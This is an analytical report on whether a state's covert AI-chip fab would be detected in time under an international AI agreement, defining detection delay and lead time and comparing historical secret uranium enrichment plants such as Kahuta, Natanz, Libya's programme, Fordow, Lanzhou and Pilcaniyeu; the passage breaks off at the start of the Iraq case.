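# Would a secret chip fab be found before it mattered? Detection times for hidden enrichment plants and build times for fabs

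## Detection delay, time to output and what counts as warning

International agreements to limit advanced AI development are so far only proposals, and most of the detailed ones work by controlling hardware. Training a leading AI system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. These chips come from a handful of factories and sit in large buildings, so inspectors can count them, unlike algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes that member states accept continuous on-site verification of the chips at declared sites, backed by measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

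Checks of this kind cover the chips that states declare. A state that meant to cheat could secretly build a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, and fill a data centre with chips that no inspector had counted. The verifiers, whether an international inspectorate or another state's intelligence service, would have to find the fab before its chips mattered.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because building a plant of the necessary size and complexity in secret is infeasible. They expect this to hold for some years and then weaken, as better algorithms let a violator do more with fewer chips, so that a smaller, simpler fab is enough. No AI agreement is in force, so no state has yet hidden a fab from one. The closest record is of uranium enrichment plants, which can make bomb material and which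 several states have built in secret. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sees plausible similarities between the two problems, in that verifiers face well-resourced adversaries and must track items with both civilian and military uses.

### Four durations and one invented fab

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want verification to give early and reliable warning, where "early" means before the violator has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage. We can measure this requirement using four durations.

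Detection delay runs from the start of construction to the moment an outside party identifies the facility and its purpose. Time to meaningful output runs from the same start until the facility has made enough product to change the strategic situation. The other two come from subtraction:

detection lead time = time to meaningful output − detection delay

usable warning = detection lead time − time needed to confirm the finding and respond to it

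A positive lead time means that the verifiers found the facility first; a negative one means that they were late.

Suppose the leaders of a state that has signed an AI agreement decide in January 2030 to build a secret fab. Workers break ground in January 2031, technicians begin installing equipment in January 2033, and the first wafers go through the line in January 2034. In September 2034, foreign analysts use an informant's account to establish that a building they have been watching is a fab for AI chips. By July 2035 the fab has made chips with the combined computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip that analysts use as a unit), which this example treats as the amount that matters. Counted from groundbreaking, the detection delay is 44 months and the time to meaningful output is 54 months, so the lead time is ten months.

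Ten months of warning can be too little. Suppose the verifiers need five months to confirm the finding, since a government about to accuse another of breaking a treaty will want more than one informant, and another seven to agree on a response and carry it out. Usable warning is then minus two months, so the fab is stopped two months too late. The existing literature offers little on these delays. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, and Wasil and colleagues leave enforcement to future work.

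### What counts as having found it

Verifiers usually detect a hidden programme gradually. In the nuclear case, according to Baker, national intelligence agencies usually volunteer tips, inspectors add what limited information they have, someone settles on a suspect site, and the inspectors then investigate it. We can separate detection along this route into four grades: suspicion of a programme, a located site, an identified purpose and public exposure.

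At the grade of suspicion, outsiders believe that a state is building something but don't know where. Customs and financial records, two of the sources that Wasil and colleagues catalogue, tend to produce this kind of knowledge, for example by showing a surge of imports that no declared plant can explain. Finding the location can still be difficult, even when few owners are trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, while its catalogue of data centres, which covers only large ones, accounts for the locations of 15 percent.

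Finding a site may not reveal its purpose. An electricity utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and legal fabs also draw power that way, so the load alone does not identify the building. Even a known fab's output can be hard to determine. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has two fabs joined by an overhead track that moves wafers between them, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole*. They function as one plant, but the United States regulates them as two and has put one of them on its trade blacklist. A satellite photograph of either building would not show what the pair produces.

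Under the definition of detection delay, a facility counts as detected only once its purpose has been identified. Public exposure may come well after that, because governments keep quiet to protect a source or to leave room for negotiation. The date of public exposure is also the easiest for outsiders to look up.

Suppose that a pattern of odd equipment purchases raises suspicion about the invented fab in March 2032, that analysts identify the building in October 2033, and that a government announces the discovery in November 2035. All figures below are in months.

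| Grade of detection | Date | Delay from decision | Delay from groundbreaking | Delay from equipment installation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of a programme | March 2032 | 26 | 14 | −10 | 40 |
| Located site | October 2033 | 45 | 33 | 9 | 21 |
| Identified purpose | September 2034 | 56 | 44 | 20 | 10 |
| Public exposure | November 2035 | 70 | 58 | 34 | −4 |

The same fab has a detection delay of 14 or 58 months from groundbreaking, depending on which event counts as detection, so the verifiers were either more than three years early or four months late. Real enrichment plants have similar gaps, so a list of cases that dates some discoveries by the first intelligence report and others by the press conference mixes different quantities.

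The top row also overstates how much warning the verifiers had. They spent 30 of its 40 months of lead time finding out where the fab was and what it made. Because that lead time starts from a bare suspicion, subtracting the same twelve months for confirmation and response does not give the usable warning time.

### When the clock starts

The choice of starting point changes the figures nearly as much. The earliest option is the decision to build, which has support in nuclear law. Under the rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, a state must provide preliminary information on a new facility as soon as it decides to build, and the agency's term "undeclared facility" includes plants still under construction. On that reading, the invented state was in breach from January 2030, and the verifiers took 56 months to identify the fab. But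 decisions leave few traces, and outsiders may learn of them decades later or never. Groundbreaking is often the first event that a satellite can photograph. Counting from equipment installation gives a delay of only 20 months. That is sometimes the only date available, because a state can set up a plant inside an existing hall or tunnel without breaking ground.

This choice of starting event does not affect lead time as long as both durations run from the same event, since the difference cancels. But if someone compared the 44-month delay, counted from groundbreaking, with the 30-month production time, counted from equipment installation, they would conclude that the verifiers were 14 months late, when in fact they were ten months early. A comparison of enrichment plants with fabs is prone to this mistake because the delays come from intelligence histories and the build times from industry.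 In this report, "start of construction" therefore always means groundbreaking or, for an existing building, the start of conversion work.

The stages of a project also differ in how visible they are. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) argues that a data centre on the seabed would need a conspicuous marine operation to build but would be much harder to find once in place, while one disguised as an ordinary industrial building produces few detectable signs during construction but may be easier to detect later. So the detection rate, the chance per year that a facility not yet found will be found, may change over a plant's life.

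If we assume for simplicity that the chance of detection stays at 20 percent a year, verifiers have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.8^4.5) of finding the hypothetical fab within its 54 months. If they need twelve months to confirm and respond, they have to find it by month 42, and the chance falls to 54 percent.

### Uranium, and the IAEA's idea of timeliness

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, to between 3 and 5 percent for most reactor fuel and to around 90 percent for weapons. Modern plants spin a gaseous uranium compound in fast centrifuges, which push the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall. A single centrifuge does very little enrichment, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them in series and in parallel.

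The separative work unit (SWU) measures enrichment effort, and a plant's capacity is the number of SWU it can deliver in a year. The standard formula assigns uranium with a uranium-235 share x the value V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)). The work equals the mass of product times its value, plus the mass of waste times its value, minus the mass of feed times its value, with all masses in kilograms. Producing 90 percent enriched uranium that contains 25 kg of uranium-235 takes about 5,400 SWU if the plant starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the waste. It takes roughly a quarter of that if the plant starts from reactor fuel enriched to 4.5 percent and leaves waste at natural concentration. A state with a stock of reactor fuel to divert can therefore reach meaningful output much sooner without building a larger plant.

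The 25 kg in that example is what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive device, allowing for losses in production. The agency also estimates conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimate is seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for highly enriched uranium oxide and other pure compounds, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched to less than 20 percent.

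The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that detection time should roughly match conversion time, so that inspectors notice missing material before it could have become a weapon. Inspectors therefore have to check a store of weapon-usable uranium far more often than a store of reactor fuel, which takes longer to convert. Estimates of conversion time assume that the cheating state already has the conversion facilities, has practised with dummy parts, and has built and tested the non-nuclear components. They exclude the time for transport and final assembly. The IAEA may accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

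These periods were worked out for material that goes missing from places inspectors already visit. A secret plant takes months or years to produce its first significant quantity, and verifiers have that time to find the plant. After that, a well-prepared state needs only weeks to process the material chemically and shape it into weapon parts.

### Chips

A fab builds circuits on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, through hundreds of steps of coating, exposure to patterned light and etching. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, it needs manufacturing equipment (above all the lithography machines that project the patterns), special materials, explicit technical knowledge, and staff with years of practice. Each generation of the technology is called a process node and labelled in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser and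 usually more efficient chips. SMIC makes AI chips for the Chinese firm Huawei at roughly 7 nanometres.

The chip industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers per month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers per month by the end of 2025. Wafer counts alone are a poor guide to output, because many of the chips on a wafer may not work. The share that work is called the yield, and it usually starts low in a new fab. The ramp is the months in which engineers raise both yield and wafer volume to their planned levels.

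Chips also differ in computing power, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. At that rate, 100,000 Ascend 910Cs would count as 60,000 H100-equivalents.

Suppose a small hypothetical fab processes 2,000 wafers a month, with room for 60 chips on each. Each accelerator uses two working chips and reaches 60 percent of an H100's performance. At a yield of 20 percent, the fab supplies 7,200 H100-equivalents a month and needs 14 months to reach 100,000. At 60 percent, it needs less than five months. A fab's time to meaningful output therefore depends heavily on how well production ramps up, as well as on construction speed.

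### Two standards of output

Meaningful output is one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium for an enrichment plant and, as a working figure, 100,000 H100-equivalents for a fab. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* uses that second figure as the scale of a covert training run. Hardware of that size would draw about 100 megawatts. Epoch AI equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so 100,000 would be about half a percent.

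The uranium standard is much firmer than the chip standard because it depends on the physics of a bomb, which has not changed, whereas the number of chips needed for a dangerous AI system depends on algorithms that keep improving. A state could also break its word with far fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents, because the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would bring chips under monitoring from the equivalent of 16 H100s. A state with its first significant quantity of uranium may be weeks from making the metal parts of a weapon, but a state whose fab has just produced 100,000 H100-equivalents still has to package the chips with memory, install them in a data centre and train a model on them. Verifiers who missed the fab could still find the data centre.

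## Enrichment plants found before they produced enough for a weapon

Foreign governments learned of four secret enrichment projects before any project had made a significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium: Kahuta in Pakistan, Natanz and Fordow in Iran, and a Libyan project that never became a full plant. All four trace back to Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment consortium, in the 1970s and used them to build Kahuta. His supply network later spread the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary.

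Sources often give only the year of an event. In those cases, the calculations below assume 1 July, so they can be off by up to six months in either direction.

### Kahuta

Khan founded a laboratory devoted to enrichment on 31 July 1976, after Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had given him control of the work, according to a chronology from the Carnegie Endowment (2005). His staff bought equipment, made prototypes, set up a pilot plant and prepared the blueprints for Kahuta all at the same time, according to a participant's memoir in Arab News, *The road to Pakistan’s uranium enrichment*. The date of groundbreaking at Kahuta is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be before the laboratory was founded, so counting from 31 July 1976 gives the longest plausible detection delay.

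The Dutch suspected Khan of spying as early as 1975, and may have had the best chance to stop him. American analysts expected Pakistan to use plutonium, the other bomb material, which a state extracts chemically from used reactor fuel, and Pakistan was openly trying to buy an extraction plant from France. In their 1974 estimate, the analysts allowed that a state might try to build a centrifuge plant in secret, but thought it "highly unlikely" that it could do so without giving some sign. The National Security Archive points out that they did not consider that the signs might come too late. On 26 April 1978 a CIA study concluded that even a very crude Pakistani device was probably many years away. *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan’s Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) reports Khan's own account that his centrifuges had enriched uranium for the first time twenty days earlier.

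Khan's purchases exposed the project. Centrifuge motors need inverters, devices that supply current at a high and steady frequency. British authorities discovered that Pakistan had bought inverters from the American firm Emerson Electric in 1977 and was trying to buy more, according to a newspaper account summarised in *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023), an entry in an online archive of British diplomatic files. Another entry, *Page 43 from FCO 372113* (2023), summarises a 1978 British assessment, based on the orders, that Pakistan was covertly assembling an enrichment plant and that construction might already have begun.

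How and when the Carter administration learned of the programme is still obscure, according to *Maintain Impediments* (Burr, 2019). It knew of indications that Pakistan was trying to acquire centrifuges by 6 October 1978, when the State Department official Joseph Nye mentioned them to Senator John Glenn. Four days earlier, the Secretary of State had told Pakistan that American aid, which Washington had cut off over the French plant, could resume on the assumption that Pakistan did not intend to develop a nuclear capability.

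Evidence of the purchases did not show where the plant was. An Australian diplomat named Baker visited a building site at Kahuta and took it for a secret nuclear establishment because of the fast work and tight security. He told a British official, and *Pages 2-3 from FCO 37/2114* (2023) summarises the official's note of the conversation. In January 1979 American analysts warned in the CIA's *Report Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* that Pakistan might already have the main components it had lacked for a plant that it was "probably" building to make highly enriched uranium for weapons, perhaps by 1982. In the same month, Saunders and Pickering (1979), in *Pakistan's Nuclear Program*, told the Secretary of State that Pakistan was moving "rapidly and secretly" and might have a nuclear explosive capability within two to four years.

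On 24 January 1979 the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, met General Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto. By his own later account, Hummel showed Zia satellite photographs of Kahuta. The United States had therefore found the site and identified its purpose by that date. Zia said the information was wrong and offered to let American experts see any place they liked, but his foreign ministry later refused to admit them.

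Satellite photographs alone would probably not have been enough to identify a centrifuge plant. *Possible Pilot Gas Centrifuge Plant at Sihala, Pakistan*, a May 1979 report by the US government's National Photographic Interpretation Center, describes a suspected pilot plant in the woods at Sihala, near Rawalpindi. It lists four new buildings and at least three renovated ones, all built or renovated between September 1977 and January 1979. The interpreters could make out possible roof vents and a possible pipeline, but no equipment and no other sign of enrichment, so the buildings could have been a centrifuge plant or many other things.

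Newspapers in India and Britain were reporting on Pakistan's enrichment programme by March 1979, and on 6 April the United States announced that it had suspended aid because of the programme. In September, Pakistan officially admitted for the first time that it was developing enrichment, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Pakistan Nuclear Chronology* (2011), a digest of press reports.

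The date of the first significant quantity is much less certain. The enrichment of April 1978 was an early experiment, and sources disagree about where it took place. The Carnegie Endowment places it at Kahuta, while the Wisconsin Project's *Pakistan Nuclear Milestones, 1955-2009* places it in Rawalpindi. Khan claimed to have reached 90 percent enrichment by early 1983, and to have told Zia on 10 December 1984 that a weapon was ready. American intelligence dated the first highly enriched uranium to 1986, according to Sublette's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program*, published by the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) also gives 1986, and says the plant started up in 1984 with serious problems. Some accounts put the start much earlier. Sublette writes that American intelligence announced in March 1979 that Kahuta had been commissioned. That cannot mean full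 operation, since Western sources in September 1981 still expected the plant to start by the end of the year.

The detection delay, counted from the founding of Khan's laboratory, was 26 months to Nye's briefing, 30 months to the latest date for identification and 32 months to public exposure. The lead time from identification was 47 months if Kahuta had a significant quantity at the start of 1983, and 89 months if it took until the middle of 1986. The 47-month figure is probably too low, because Khan's date marks the first uranium enriched to 90 percent, and the plant would have needed more time to accumulate 25 kg.

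Four to seven years of lead time did not stop the plant. American law required the government to end most aid to a state that imported enrichment technology without accepting inspections. The Carter administration complied but did not expect the cutoff to work. In March 1979, the officials who drew up its options called the prospects "poor". In April, Hummel offered to restore economic aid if Pakistan kept enrichment to a research scale, but no agreement followed. In November, the special envoy Gerard Smith asked British, French, Dutch and West German officials to take a harder line and found "little enthusiasm".

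Export controls came late and did not stop every shipment. Britain acted on the inverters only after Pakistan had obtained some, and Khan's engineers soon learned to make their own. In August 1980, after a tip from British customs, Canadian police seized 19 boxes of equipment at a Montreal airport. The suspects' records showed that ten other shipments of inverters had already gone to Pakistan.

American priorities changed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, because the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". In September 1981 Pakistan accepted a six-year package of $3.2 billion from the Reagan administration, and the next month the Senate voted to waive the ban on aid. By then American officials did not expect Kahuta to produce enough material for a test before 1983, according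 to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, so there was still time for a stronger response.

The United States got no usable warning from this lead time. Confirmation took months, but the United States never found an effective response it was willing to use, so no amount of lead time would have been enough. Verifiers of an AI agreement could face the same problem if the state building a secret fab were an ally they needed for something else.

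### Natanz

Iran began building two enrichment plants at Natanz, in the centre of the country, in 2001. The smaller was a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, and the larger, mostly underground, had room for about 50,000. Western intelligence services had suspected an Iranian centrifuge programme since the 1990s because of what Iran was trying to buy. If suspicion counts as detection, it came several years before construction began, but this suspicion concerned the country and could not have led an inspector to Natanz.

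On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named Natanz at a press conference in Washington. It described the site as a plant for making nuclear fuel but did not identify it as an enrichment plant. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published commercial satellite photographs and concluded that Iran was building a centrifuge plant there. American intelligence had probably been watching the site before the press conference, and the source of the exiles' information is still disputed.

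The head of the IAEA visited in February 2003 and saw more than a hundred centrifuges standing in the pilot plant. Iran first fed uranium gas into a centrifuge there in June 2003, about six months after outsiders had identified the plant's purpose. Counted from mid-2001, the detection delay was 13 months to public exposure and 17 months to public identification of the plant's purpose. Unusually, the exiles announced the location before analysts had worked out what the buildings were for. Governments may have identified the plant earlier, in which case the true delay was shorter.

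Lead time is harder to state because, as far as outsiders know, Natanz has not produced weapon-grade uranium. The nearest substitute is the date when it had enough reactor-grade uranium to make one bomb's worth if Iran enriched it further. It reached roughly that point in early 2009, with about a tonne of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride. That was 74 months after its purpose was identified and 78 months after its public exposure. Both figures are minimum lead times, because the further enrichment would have taken longer.

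They are also partly a result of the discovery. Under pressure from Britain, France and Germany, Iran suspended enrichment for a little over two years between late 2003 and early 2006. If the plant had stayed secret, Iran would have had no reason to stop. Without the suspension, the lead time would have been about four years, and even that assumes Iran's engineers would have solved their technical problems at the same pace in secret.

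Iran kept the Natanz plant, but the response to its discovery, unlike the response to Kahuta, let inspectors visit the plant and measure its output from 2003. To use its uranium for a bomb, Iran would have had to divert material the inspectors were counting or expel them, and either would have been a warning.

### Libya

Libya later told the IAEA that it had decided in July 1995 to revive its nuclear programme. In 1997 Khan's network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and most of the parts for 200 more. Technicians at Al Hashan, near Tripoli, ran the first machine successfully in October 2000 and began assembling small test cascades, which are groups of connected centrifuges. In 2002 they dismantled these and moved the equipment to another site. Libya said it had never put uranium into any of the machines.

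Libya planned to install 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type in the full plant. Parts for these began to arrive in quantity in late 2002, but they did not include rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes and are the hardest components to make. Libya was still years from being able to operate such a plant and might never have managed it.

Foreign agencies learned of the purchases well before they saw any centrifuges. In April 2000 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the government, noted evidence that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. British and American services then followed the network for more than three years. In October 2003 they arranged for a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to be diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed containers of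 centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

The Libyan sites were discovered only afterwards, when Muammar Gaddafi's government let British and American experts tour them in October and December 2003. On 19 December, Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. The seizure of the cargo was only part of the reason, since Libya had already approached Britain about a settlement in March.

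The agencies knew of the purchases six months before construction of the test cascades in October 2000 and saw the sites about 38 months after it. Measured from the first deliveries in 1997, the delays were about 33 months for the purchases and 78 months for the sites. Neither starting date gives a lead time in months, because Libya had no plant that was on its way to producing a significant quantity. The agencies were early, but how early depends on a guess about whether Libya could have obtained the rotors and run the machines.

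Of the four cases, only Libya's ended with the state handing over its equipment. It was also the easiest to detect, because Libya bought nearly everything from one foreign network that intelligence services had already penetrated. Tracking purchases would give much less warning if a state made its own machines, as Pakistan learned to do with inverters. The chance of finding a covert fab this way would depend on how much of its manufacturing equipment came from abroad.

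### Fordow

On 25 September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a second enrichment plant, in tunnels on a Revolutionary Guard base near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant in a letter four days earlier, apparently after learning that foreign intelligence services had found it. When inspectors arrived in late October, construction was at an advanced stage but no centrifuges were in place, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009), which summarises the IAEA's findings.

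American officials told reporters that they had been watching the tunnels for several years and that Barack Obama had learned of the plant before he took office in January 2009. That month is therefore a reasonable latest date for when they identified its purpose. The officials did not say publicly what first drew their attention to the site.

Sources disagree about when construction of Fordow began. Iran told the IAEA that it started in 2007, when it took over an existing underground military site. According to Iran Watch, work at the site began between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, by Albright, Pabian and Stricker, concludes that construction began as early as 2002, as part of a military project to make weapon-grade uranium. It draws on Iran's nuclear archive, which Israel seized in Tehran in early 2018. The archive contains a photograph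 of the plant's support buildings under construction, which the paper dates to 2004 or earlier, and tunnel diagrams that match the entrances visible in satellite images.

| Start of construction | Basis | Months to January 2009 (purpose identified) | Months to September 2009 (public exposure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Iran's nuclear archive | 78 | 87 |
| 2006 | Work resumed at the site | 30 | 39 |
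| 2007 | Iran's statement to the IAEA | 18 | 27 |

The delay before public exposure was thus either a little over two years or more than seven. Much of the disagreement is about why the tunnels were dug. If the military dug them for something else, the delay should be counted from their conversion to an enrichment plant, and Iran's date could be right. If an enrichment plant was planned from the beginning, the delay should be counted from the first digging.

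The archive is better evidence than Iran's statement. Its documents date from the time of the work, they give the project's purpose, and their diagrams match satellite images that Israel did not control. Iran also had a legal reason to give 2007 as the start date. In 2003 it had agreed to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them. In March 2007 it announced a return to an older rule, under which it needed to report a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA did not accept that Iran could make this change alone, but a 2007 start let Iran argue that it had broken no rule.

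Even so, 87 months may overstate how long there was much to find. Iran reorganised its weapons programme in 2003 and later moved the site from military to civilian control, and the archive does not cover what happened to the plant after that. If work stopped until 2006, as Iran Watch's chronology suggests, the plant was hidden for seven years but under active construction for perhaps four or five.

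Albright and colleagues believe that neither Western intelligence nor the IAEA knew of the original military project until 2018. An analyst recording the case in 2009 and counting from when work resumed would have entered a delay of 39 months, but evidence from the archive more than doubled that figure nine years later.

The dispute does not affect lead time. American intelligence judged in 2009 that enrichment would not begin before 2010, and that the plant's planned 3,000 centrifuges could make enough highly enriched uranium for about one weapon a year. On those figures, the plant could have produced its first significant quantity no earlier than January 2011, 24 months after its purpose was identified and 15 months after it was publicly exposed.

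According to the archive, the original design started from low-enriched uranium rather than natural uranium, which Albright and colleagues say would have roughly tripled annual output. The planners expected enough for at least one or two weapons a year. At two a year, the lead times shrink to 18 and 9 months. But Iran would have needed a supply of low-enriched uranium, and its known stock was at Natanz, where inspectors might have noticed a withdrawal.

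Analysts also disagreed about how much the plant could have produced. In November 2009 the Federation of American Scientists calculated that Fordow was too small to be useful for power reactors or weapons, while the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that it could make up to twice as much weapon-grade uranium as the Federation had estimated. A lower output would have given verifiers more time.

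Inspectors had their own reasons to suspect a military purpose. One of the two halls had piping suited to low-enriched uranium. In the other, Iranian workers were removing the pipes and cutting away rock to make more room. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed larger equipment. Several inspectors thought Iran was getting rid of evidence that the hall was designed for weapon-grade uranium, because such a hall would need smaller feed tanks and less space. Albright and colleagues find this explanation the most convincing, but acknowledge that some evidence contradicts it and not everyone accepts it.

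Exposure changed how Iran used the plant but did not close it. Fordow began enriching in December 2011, under IAEA inspection. In June 2025, nearly 16 years after the announcement, it was still important enough for the United States to bomb.

### The four cases compared

All delays and lead times in the table are in months. Kahuta's delays are upper limits because they are counted from its earliest plausible start date. Fordow's lead times are projections based on the American estimate and the archive's design figures.

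| | Kahuta | Natanz | Libya | Fordow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of construction | After July 1976 | 2001 | October 2000 (test cascades only) | 2002, 2006 or 2007 |
| First foreign suspicion | 1977–78; Washington by October 1978 | 1990s, of a national programme | April 2000, of purchases | Several years before exposure |
| Site located | By January 1979 | By August 2002 | Late 2003 | By January 2009 |
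| Purpose identified | By January 1979 | By December 2002 | Late 2003 | By January 2009 |
| Public exposure | April 1979 | August 2002 | December 2003 | September 2009 |
| First enrichment | April 1978 (experimental) | June 2003 (test) | None | December 2011, under inspection |
| First significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium | 1983–86 | None known | None | None known |
| Source of discovery | Inverter purchases | Exile group and satellite photographs | Penetration of Khan's network | Western intelligence; original lead not public |
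| Delay to first suspicion | 26 | Negative | −6 | Unknown |
| Delay to identified purpose | 30 | 17 | 38 | 18–78 |
| Delay to public exposure | 32 | 13 | 38 | 27–87 |
| Lead time from identified purpose | 47–89 | At least 74, to one bomb's worth of low-enriched uranium | No end point | 18–24 |
| Lead time from public exposure | 45–87 | At least 78, on the same basis | No end point | 9–15 |

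## Enrichment plants found late, misjudged or missed

Foreign governments did worse with five other enrichment plants: Lanzhou in China, Pilcaniyeu in Argentina, Tarmiya in Iraq, and Yongbyon and Kangson in North Korea. In each case, they went wrong in at least one of four steps: suspecting that a plant existed, locating it, identifying its purpose, and judging how soon it would produce.

Neither China nor Argentina had agreed to declare its plant, so neither broke an agreement by hiding it. Their cases still show how well foreign intelligence services could follow such a project. Where only the year of an event is known, the calculations again use 1 July.

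### Lanzhou

China began building an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, in the north-west, in 1958 with Soviet help. The plant used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers and the lighter uranium-235 gets through slightly more easily. Diffusion needs very large buildings and a lot of electricity, so a diffusion plant is much easier to see from the air than a centrifuge plant.

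Aerial photographs from September 1959 showed the outside of the main building largely finished, but American analysts took years to be sure what it was. In the CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962), they only suspected that it was a diffusion plant and believed it was incomplete. By July 1963 they had new photographs and were sure it was a diffusion plant, because it resembled those in the Soviet Union.

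They then misjudged its progress. In the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), they reasoned that the building was big enough for making reactor fuel but that weapon-grade uranium would need at least twice the floor area. The hydroelectric station apparently meant to power the plant was unfinished, and only two of a probable 38 transformers were in place. The Soviet technicians had left by mid-1960. The analysts concluded that Lanzhou could not make weapon-grade uranium before 1966, and more likely not until 1968 or 1969. It made its first highly enriched uranium in January 1964, six months after they wrote.

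Analysts had a second chance to correct the mistake in August 1964, when photographs showed a 325-foot tower and instrument bunkers at Lop Nor, in the western desert. They were now convinced that this was a nuclear test site and that it could be ready in about two months. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) admitted that it was "incongruous" to prepare a site so far ahead of a bomb. But the analysts expected China to use plutonium, and the only plutonium reactor they had found, at Baotou, could not supply enough for a test before mid-1965. They still described Lanzhou as incomplete. They attributed the mismatch to uneven planning and judged that a test would probably come after the end of 1964.

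China tested a bomb on 16 October 1964, 51 days after that estimate. US Air Force data showed that the bomb used highly enriched uranium, which startled American officials, according to the National Security Archive. Even after the test, analysts supposed that Lanzhou had only partly enriched the uranium and that China had finished the work by an electromagnetic process, according to a 1965 estimate reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States, the State Department's documentary series.

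The detection delay from mid-1958 was 46 months to the suspicion recorded in April 1962 and 61 months to the confident identification in July 1963. The test is a reasonable marker for meaningful output, although the bomb may have used only about 15 kg of uranium, less than a significant quantity. The lead time from identification to the test was 15 months.

The 15-month lead time at Lanzhou was less useful than it looks, because analysts believed in July 1963 that they had at least 29 months, and more likely about five years. A government that planned its response around that estimate would have acted too late. The definition of usable warning assumes that verifiers know roughly when output will become meaningful, and in this case they did not.

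American analysts made a similar mistake with China's second diffusion plant, at Jinkouhe in Sichuan, which started up in 1970. Arms Control Wonk's *Historical Note on the Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant* quotes a 1972 Defense Intelligence Agency estimate that the plant was still under construction and would probably be fully operational by late 1974. A 1974 estimate moved the date to 1975. The analysts knew where the plant was and what it was for, but not that it was already running. Verifiers could have the same trouble tracking how a fab increases production.

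### Pilcaniyeu

Argentina began a secret diffusion plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, in 1978. On 18 November 1983, three weeks before the military government handed power to an elected president, the head of the atomic energy commission, Carlos Castro Madero, announced that Argentina had learned to enrich uranium. The government had told Brazil, its regional rival, shortly before the announcement.

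As far as the public record shows, no foreign government had known of the plant. Detection had failed at the first step, suspicion, so nobody was looking for a site. An intelligence service may have had evidence it has never released, but the United States appears to have been surprised.

The project was hard to notice for two reasons. Argentina had an open nuclear industry, including power reactors and a laboratory for extracting plutonium, and foreign analysts worried mainly about the plutonium, as they did with Pakistan and China. Argentine engineers also developed much of the enrichment technology at home, so they made fewer foreign purchases of the kind that gave away Kahuta.

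The plant went undetected for 65 months, until Argentina chose to reveal it. It never made a significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium, so no lead time can be calculated. Its engineers had persistent technical trouble and made only small amounts of low-enriched uranium in the 1980s. Argentina later invited Brazil's president to visit the plant, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear facilities.

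The record of secret plants is also biased, because it leaves out projects that stayed secret, and those have the longest detection delays. If Argentina had quietly closed Pilcaniyeu instead of announcing it, historians might never have heard of it.

### Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it to declare its nuclear material and accept IAEA inspections. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret enrichment programme. From 1982 its scientists concentrated on electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions and the lighter ions follow a tighter curve into a separate collector. The United States had used such machines, called calutrons, to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned them because they were slow and expensive to run.

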